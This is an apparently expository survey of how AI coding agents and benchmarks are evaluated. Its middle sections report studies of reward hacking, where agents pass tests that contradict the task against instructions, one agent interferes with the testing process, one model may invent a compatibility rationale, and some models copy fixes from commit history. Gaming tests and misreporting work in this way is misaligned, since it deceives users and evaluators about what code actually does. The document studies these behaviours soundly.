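Maintainers' accounts of recent models differ. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program library called SwiftTerm, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the changes people send him. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) says the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) still sees many changes to the database engine DataFusion that are "correct" but solve the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Lamb had about 500 open proposals by mid-October, many probably from people who had typed a short prompt and not read the result. Both accounts can be true if newer models write better code but more people send in code without checking that the project needs it.

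### Code that implements the wrong algorithm

Developers can write tests for a bug fix because they know what the fixed program should do. Testing a program that reproduces a research paper's method is much harder. Its results vary with random numbers, software versions and computing budget, so comparing them with the paper's results can't prove whether the program follows the method.

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' code directly with the text of the paper it is meant to implement. It breaks 30 machine-learning papers from 2025 into 1,491 claims about how to implement their methods. Language models proposed the claims and people reviewed them, rejecting about 17%. Each claim describes one decision that a reader can check in the code. For instance, a paper on image generation might specify training on batches of 768 images. A program that uses batches of 64 will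 run just as smoothly, but it doesn't follow the paper's method.

GPT-5.5 scored each claim on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. A claim got 0.5 if the code contained the main logic but lacked an important step, and 0.25 if the code replaced the central mechanism with something else. People checked 200 of these scores and agreed with about 87% of them.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Average score |
|---|---|---|
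| Numbers, such as settings and thresholds | 523 | 0.290 |
| Formulas and steps of the algorithm | 503 | 0.244 |
| Order of the steps | 165 | 0.190 |
| Experiments, such as datasets and comparisons | 300 | 0.160 |

Hu and colleagues tested four models, each with three sets of tools, and the average score was 0.221. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a system designed to reproduce papers, scored 0.301. Claims about experiments probably scored lowest because each one can require a whole component with many details to get right.

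One of the three toolsets, OpenHands, lets a model run its code, read the errors and try again. Compared with a basic set of tools, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.093 but the other three models' scores by 0.014 or less. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that feedback from running code helps make the code run but does little to make it faithful. Feedback from compiler errors had much the same effect on the Lean translations.

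Hu and colleagues argue that code can run cleanly while implementing the wrong algorithm, but they never ran the finished programs. The study therefore doesn't show how many programs did this, and the number can't be worked out from its scores, since some low scores have other causes. An automatic keyword search of GPT-5.5's explanations for the 7,034 claims that scored zero attributed 40.8% to code that did something other than what the paper specified and 16.2% to unfinished placeholders. The 40.8% figure is the study's closest measure of wrong algorithms, but a keyword search is a crude way to find them.

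### Tests that contradict the task

All the failures so far could be honest mistakes, made because the model misread an issue, overlooked a convention or lacked the ability to do the task. But an agent that can see the tests may also write code to pass them when the task calls for something else, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Evaluators can't tell from a failed hidden test whether the cause was reward hacking or a mistake.

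Zhong and colleagues found a way to distinguish misunderstanding a task from writing code just to pass its tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and had a language model alter the tests so that they conflicted with the written task. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and one altered test requires the function to report that 7 isn't prime. A correct function fails this test. A model that had misunderstood what a prime number is would probably fail several others. To pass them all, a function has to classify the other numbers correctly and 7 incorrectly, and the only reason to write it that way is to pass the altered test.

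In a second version, the altered tests require two different results from the same input, so no ordinary reading of the task, right or wrong, should produce code that passes. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to put the written task first, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one altered result.

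GPT-5 passed the contradictory tests on 92% of contest problems with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strict one. The model could evidently do what the user wanted when the prompt was clear, which is one of the conditions in the Codex paper's definition of a misaligned model. But the loosest prompt also told the model to pass all the tests, so the request contradicted itself. Passes under that prompt are therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and less troubling than those under the strict prompt.

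The set-up may also have caused some of those passes by making agents keep going for a fixed number of turns. When GPT-5 could stop and ask a person for help, its pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Even a contradiction between tests doesn't separate the two cases perfectly. In the altered astropy task, one test checks the error message for `random_attr` and another checks it for `prop`. Zhong and colleagues treat these as incompatible, but a message naming both the missing attribute and the property that needed it would pass both tests and be a reasonable fix. They confirmed that the human patch failed the altered tests, but this doesn't rule out every other honest solution.

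In another case, the task was to stop relying on two outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and explained that it was keeping the program compatible with older settings. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up this reason or had misunderstood the task.

### Shortcuts on tasks that agents can solve

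Agents might behave differently when an honest solution exists. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and access to the test files. The researchers held out some tests, and a person reviewed any solution that an automatic check flagged.

The tests matched the written task on 145 of the problems. The other nine were ambiguous, mostly because several answers were valid but the tests accepted only one.

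| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct, clear problems | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Reward hacking, clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Partial method that suits the tests, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Reward hacking, ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Reward hacking was rare on the clear problems, with five cases in 435 attempts. In the one case from Gemini, the agent interfered with the testing process, which probably went against the user's intent, but its final program was correct and did what the user intended.

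The much higher rates on ambiguous problems come from only nine tasks, but they are still informative. An agent whose valid solution is wrongly rejected by the tests has little choice but to fail or cater to them. Gabor and colleagues point out that some of the behavior *ImpossibleBench* counts as cheating, such as correcting a mistaken test, is arguably what a user would want, although the agents had instructions not to do it.

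Partial solutions are the hardest to judge. A program may solve small inputs properly and guess on large ones, which could be a shortcut or the best the model could manage. Gabor and colleagues call these solutions misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking. Three of Claude's partial solutions passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking, three were partial methods, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. These different causes matter for *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking by the difference between visible and hidden test results. It has agents build whole systems, from small file readers to operating-system kernels, and the failures it describes mostly involve features that work separately but not together. A difference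 in results shows that the visible tests overstated the quality of the work, but it doesn't identify the cause.

A May 2026 update to *EvilGenie* added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time, though rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues warn that the behaviour may only have moved to harder tasks, because the models improved while the test problems stayed the same.

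Another language model can read the code to help tell a shortcut from a mistake. On *EvilGenie*'s clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Larger projects are harder to judge. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

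## When the intent check itself is wrong

An intent check that rejects correct code lowers the measured conversion rate, and one that accepts incorrect code raises it. Part of any gap between validity and intent can therefore come from the check. Audits of several benchmarks have found faults common enough to change how their scores should be read.

### Reference answers that failed

The simplest way to test an intent check is to run it on an answer that should pass. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran IaC-Eval's own example configurations, 89% passed `terraform init` but only 59% passed `terraform plan`. Causes of failure included syntax errors, missing files and deprecated settings.

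The policy does the scoring, so it can be correct even when the example is broken. But for about four requests in ten, the original example could not be used to confirm that the policy accepts a correct answer. The researchers repaired the examples and corrected 117 of the 458 policies (26%), some because they contained errors and others because they accepted only the example's particular implementation. They probably missed a few faulty policies, because the doubtful rejection of GPT-4o's answer to request 27, which left a setting at its default, came after the corrections.

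In DevIntent, 11 of the 49 problems initially failed an audit. Haing and colleagues checked whether a program could pass each stated test using only the information in the ambiguous prompt. Nine problems failed this check because of type errors, output format issues, or a hidden requirement that had leaked into the stated test. Running the reference solutions then exposed errors in the tests for two more.

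A leak of this kind hides violations. If the stated test for the list problem had used an unsorted list, every solution that kept the order of first appearance would have failed it and so would not have counted toward the violation rate.

After the repairs, the reference solutions passed every test. This shows that at least one program can pass, but other correct programs might still fail. A policy that requires the reference solution's exact implementation will accept that solution but reject other correct ones. To expose this fault, somebody has to write a second correct solution with a different implementation.

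### OpenAI's two audits

Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a second review, which covered the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

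The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description left out. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to show type hints. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named helper fails before any test runs. In another task, the tests cover three bugs that the human developer fixed in one function, but the description given to the agent covers only one of them.

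A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the human fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that name from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in the meantime.

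That recommendation lasted only until later in 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Coding agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
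|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was tests that checked too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The other kinds of fault were tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements, and prompts that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example where the description specified one space and the hidden test required two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, because tests from real projects are written to check one particular change.

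Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but if 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks were broken, at most 72.6% were sound. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Loose tests or memory of the human fix could explain these passes.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate was lower

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, June 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is higher mostly because it is a share of 138 hard problems, while Epoch AI's is a share of all 500.

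Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved. They inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, the invalid problems among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark, or about 10% if the rate also holds for problems that only one or two systems had solved.

OpenAI's 59.4% is 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. So the two estimates are much closer than they look, but they still disagree. OpenAI had at least six reviewers per problem, which gave each fault more chances of being noticed, and this may explain part of the remaining gap. A difference in standards is a less convincing explanation, because Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict to get an upper bound.

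Both audits started from problems that models had failed, so they were good at finding tests that reject correct code but poor at finding tests that accept wrong code. Another group of researchers wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that these tests reject 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests, or 18.6%. Some of those rejections are also mistaken.

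### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose an intent check accepts right code with probability *a* and wrong code with probability *b*, and the true conversion rate is *p*. Among valid outputs, a share *ap* is right and accepted, and a share *b*(1 − *p*) is wrong and accepted. The measured rate is

*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

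For example, if *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.05, a measured rate of 73% corresponds to a true rate of (0.73 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05) = 0.68/0.80 = 85%.

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 85% | 73% |
| 100% | 85% |

With these values, the check overstates true rates below 25% and understates rates above it. It also shrinks differences between methods, so a real improvement of ten points appears as eight.

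The last row shows the upper limit on *q*. The first equation is equivalent to *q* = *a* − (*a* − *b*)(1 − *p*). When *a* is greater than *b*, the subtracted term is never negative, so *q* can't exceed *a*, however good the model is. A conversion rate that stays flat while validity rises, as in the Terraform experiments, may have reached this limit, but only if nearly all of the policies' rejections were mistaken. The researchers labeled 26 of the baseline's 42 failures as caused by a missing or mismatched resource, so the limit probably explains only part of the plateau.

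The formula can also show that an assumed error rate is wrong. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reports that its audit of SWE-Bench Pro found 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If these are shares of wrong and right patches respectively, then *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.08, and the formula corrects the best score of 80.3% to an impossible 108%. Those error rates therefore can't be right for that model on those tasks. One possible reason is copying. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had taken the solution from a project's commit history. A copied solution has the function names and spacing that the tests require, so the tests would almost never reject it.

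### Estimating the two error rates

To estimate *a* and *b*, people need to label a sample of outputs as right or wrong without seeing the check's verdicts. The share of right outputs that the check accepted estimates *a*, and the share of wrong outputs that it accepted estimates *b*. The sample has to include both accepted and rejected outputs, because a team that reviews only rejections will find false failures but cannot estimate *b*.

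Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the corrected rate. If *q* comes from *n* outputs, and people have labelled *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate of *p* is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀] / (*a* − *b*)².

If *a* = 0.85 was estimated from 50 right scripts and *b* = 0.05 from 50 wrong ones, the corrected rate for the 73% from 170 valid scripts is 85%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The margin would be about 8 points if *a* and *b* were known exactly. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from *a*, because most of the scripts are right. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest first labelling about ten right and ten wrong outputs, then using the results to decide where more labels would help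 most.

The correction works badly when the check barely distinguishes right code from wrong. The denominator is then small, which makes the estimate unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of two points in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected one.

A more basic problem is that *a* and *b* may not stay the same from one model to the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had three language models judge patches from successive versions of coding agents, using SWE-bench's tests as the reference. The judges accepted more of the failed patches when the agent was more capable. Correcting a new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

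Dividing by *a* − *b* also magnifies changes in the judge's errors. If such a change raises the new version's measured rate by four points, and *a* − *b* is 0.2, the corrected rate comes out 20 points too high. Li recommends labelling a sample of current outputs from both versions on the same tasks. The errors of a fixed set of tests can also differ between models, because a patch from a model that remembers a name such as `edit_only` passes where an equally good patch from another model fails.

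### Partial credit and several right answers

One proposal for a check that needs less correction is to stop treating all code that fails its tests as worthless. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) asked 49 professional programmers to rate short Python functions written by five early models. Of the 290 functions in the final analysis, 213 failed their tests, and the programmers rated 90 of those (42%) as at least somewhat useful. They rated all but two of the 77 that passed as at least somewhat useful.

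The programmers' ratings closely tracked the effort needed to fix the code, with a correlation of 0.94. In one example, a function for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests but could be fixed by adding one call to take the absolute value. The researchers tried a score that gives full marks to passing code and gives failing code credit for resembling a reference solution. This score had a correlation of 0.70 with the programmers' ratings, compared with 0.61 for pass or fail alone.

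The 42% isn't a typical rate, because the researchers deliberately included many problems where the test result and the resemblance to the reference disagreed, and the programmers could see a correct solution while they rated. Usefulness also differs from intent. A near miss saves time for a programmer who will read and repair it, but it doesn't help someone who runs the code without reading it. The message queue that keeps messages for 1440 seconds instead of 86,400 has almost the same text as the correct version, so it would get nearly full marks for resemblance.

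Giving credit for each requirement met avoids that particular mistake. For instance, it can show that data-processing programs that all failed a strict comparison still met about four-fifths of their requirements. But an average over requirements can hide the one failure that matters, so it should be reported alongside the pass rate, not instead of it.

Another remedy is to accept more than one implementation. The pyreverse tests could examine the finished diagram and ignore the helper's name. The policy for request 27 could accept a web server environment whether the code sets the tier or leaves it at the default. These changes raise *a*, but loosening a check carelessly also lets more wrong code pass, which raises *b*. Running the loosened check on a few deliberately broken programs would show whether *b* has risen.

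Human reviewers can recognise a good solution that nobody anticipated, but they don't always agree. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Shi and colleagues in which human raters were unanimous on only 70.4% of 115 patches for bugs at Google. An automatic check has no agreed human answer to match on the rest.

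### Language models as judges

Shi and colleagues tested a compromise in which developers refine a list of criteria for each bug and a language model applies it. On the patches where the raters agreed, the model accepted 94% of the valid ones. The survey's other figures imply that it also accepted about a fifth of the invalid ones. Its agreement with people was 0.75 on these patches and 0.57 on the disputed ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

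Judges without such criteria do worse, and they can err in either direction. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models a requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each task had a correct version and a buggy one, and the models couldn't run tests. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models the harder job of reviewing 90 patches to the web framework Django, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. These models could run code and write their own tests. The last row below pools their results over the three models and three levels of effort.

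| Judge and task | Right code accepted (*a*) | Wrong code accepted (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval, verdict only | 73.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval, with explanation and fix | 26.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval, verdict only | 73.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP, verdict only | 41.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 5.5 models, Django patches | 91% | 59% |

The models in Jin and Chen's study seldom accepted buggy code but rejected much correct code. GPT-4o rejected far more correct code when asked to explain its verdict and fix any faults, perhaps because a request for a fix suggests that something needs fixing. In 14.1% of the false rejections across all five models, the model had invented a requirement. In nearly half, it claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it.

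The Claude 5.5 models made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong patches. These patches had already passed one set of tests, and their faults were harder to see than a planted bug. The prompt also told the reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The result therefore doesn't mean that newer judges are worse. More effort helped, and Claude Opus 5.5 went from accepting 67% of the wrong patches at low effort to 45% at high effort, the lowest rate in the study.

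A reviewer with these error rates improves only slightly on the tests alone. The stronger tests reject about 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the original tests. With the pooled values of *a* and *b*, adding a model's review would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83% to 89%, but it would also reject about 9% of the correct patches.

The labels behind these rates are also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90, they changed 11, mostly because a stronger test had enforced a detail that the issue didn't mention. That left 55 patches labelled "wrong". For 32 of them, the issue may not require the behaviour the failing test checks, so some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may have been correct readings of the request.
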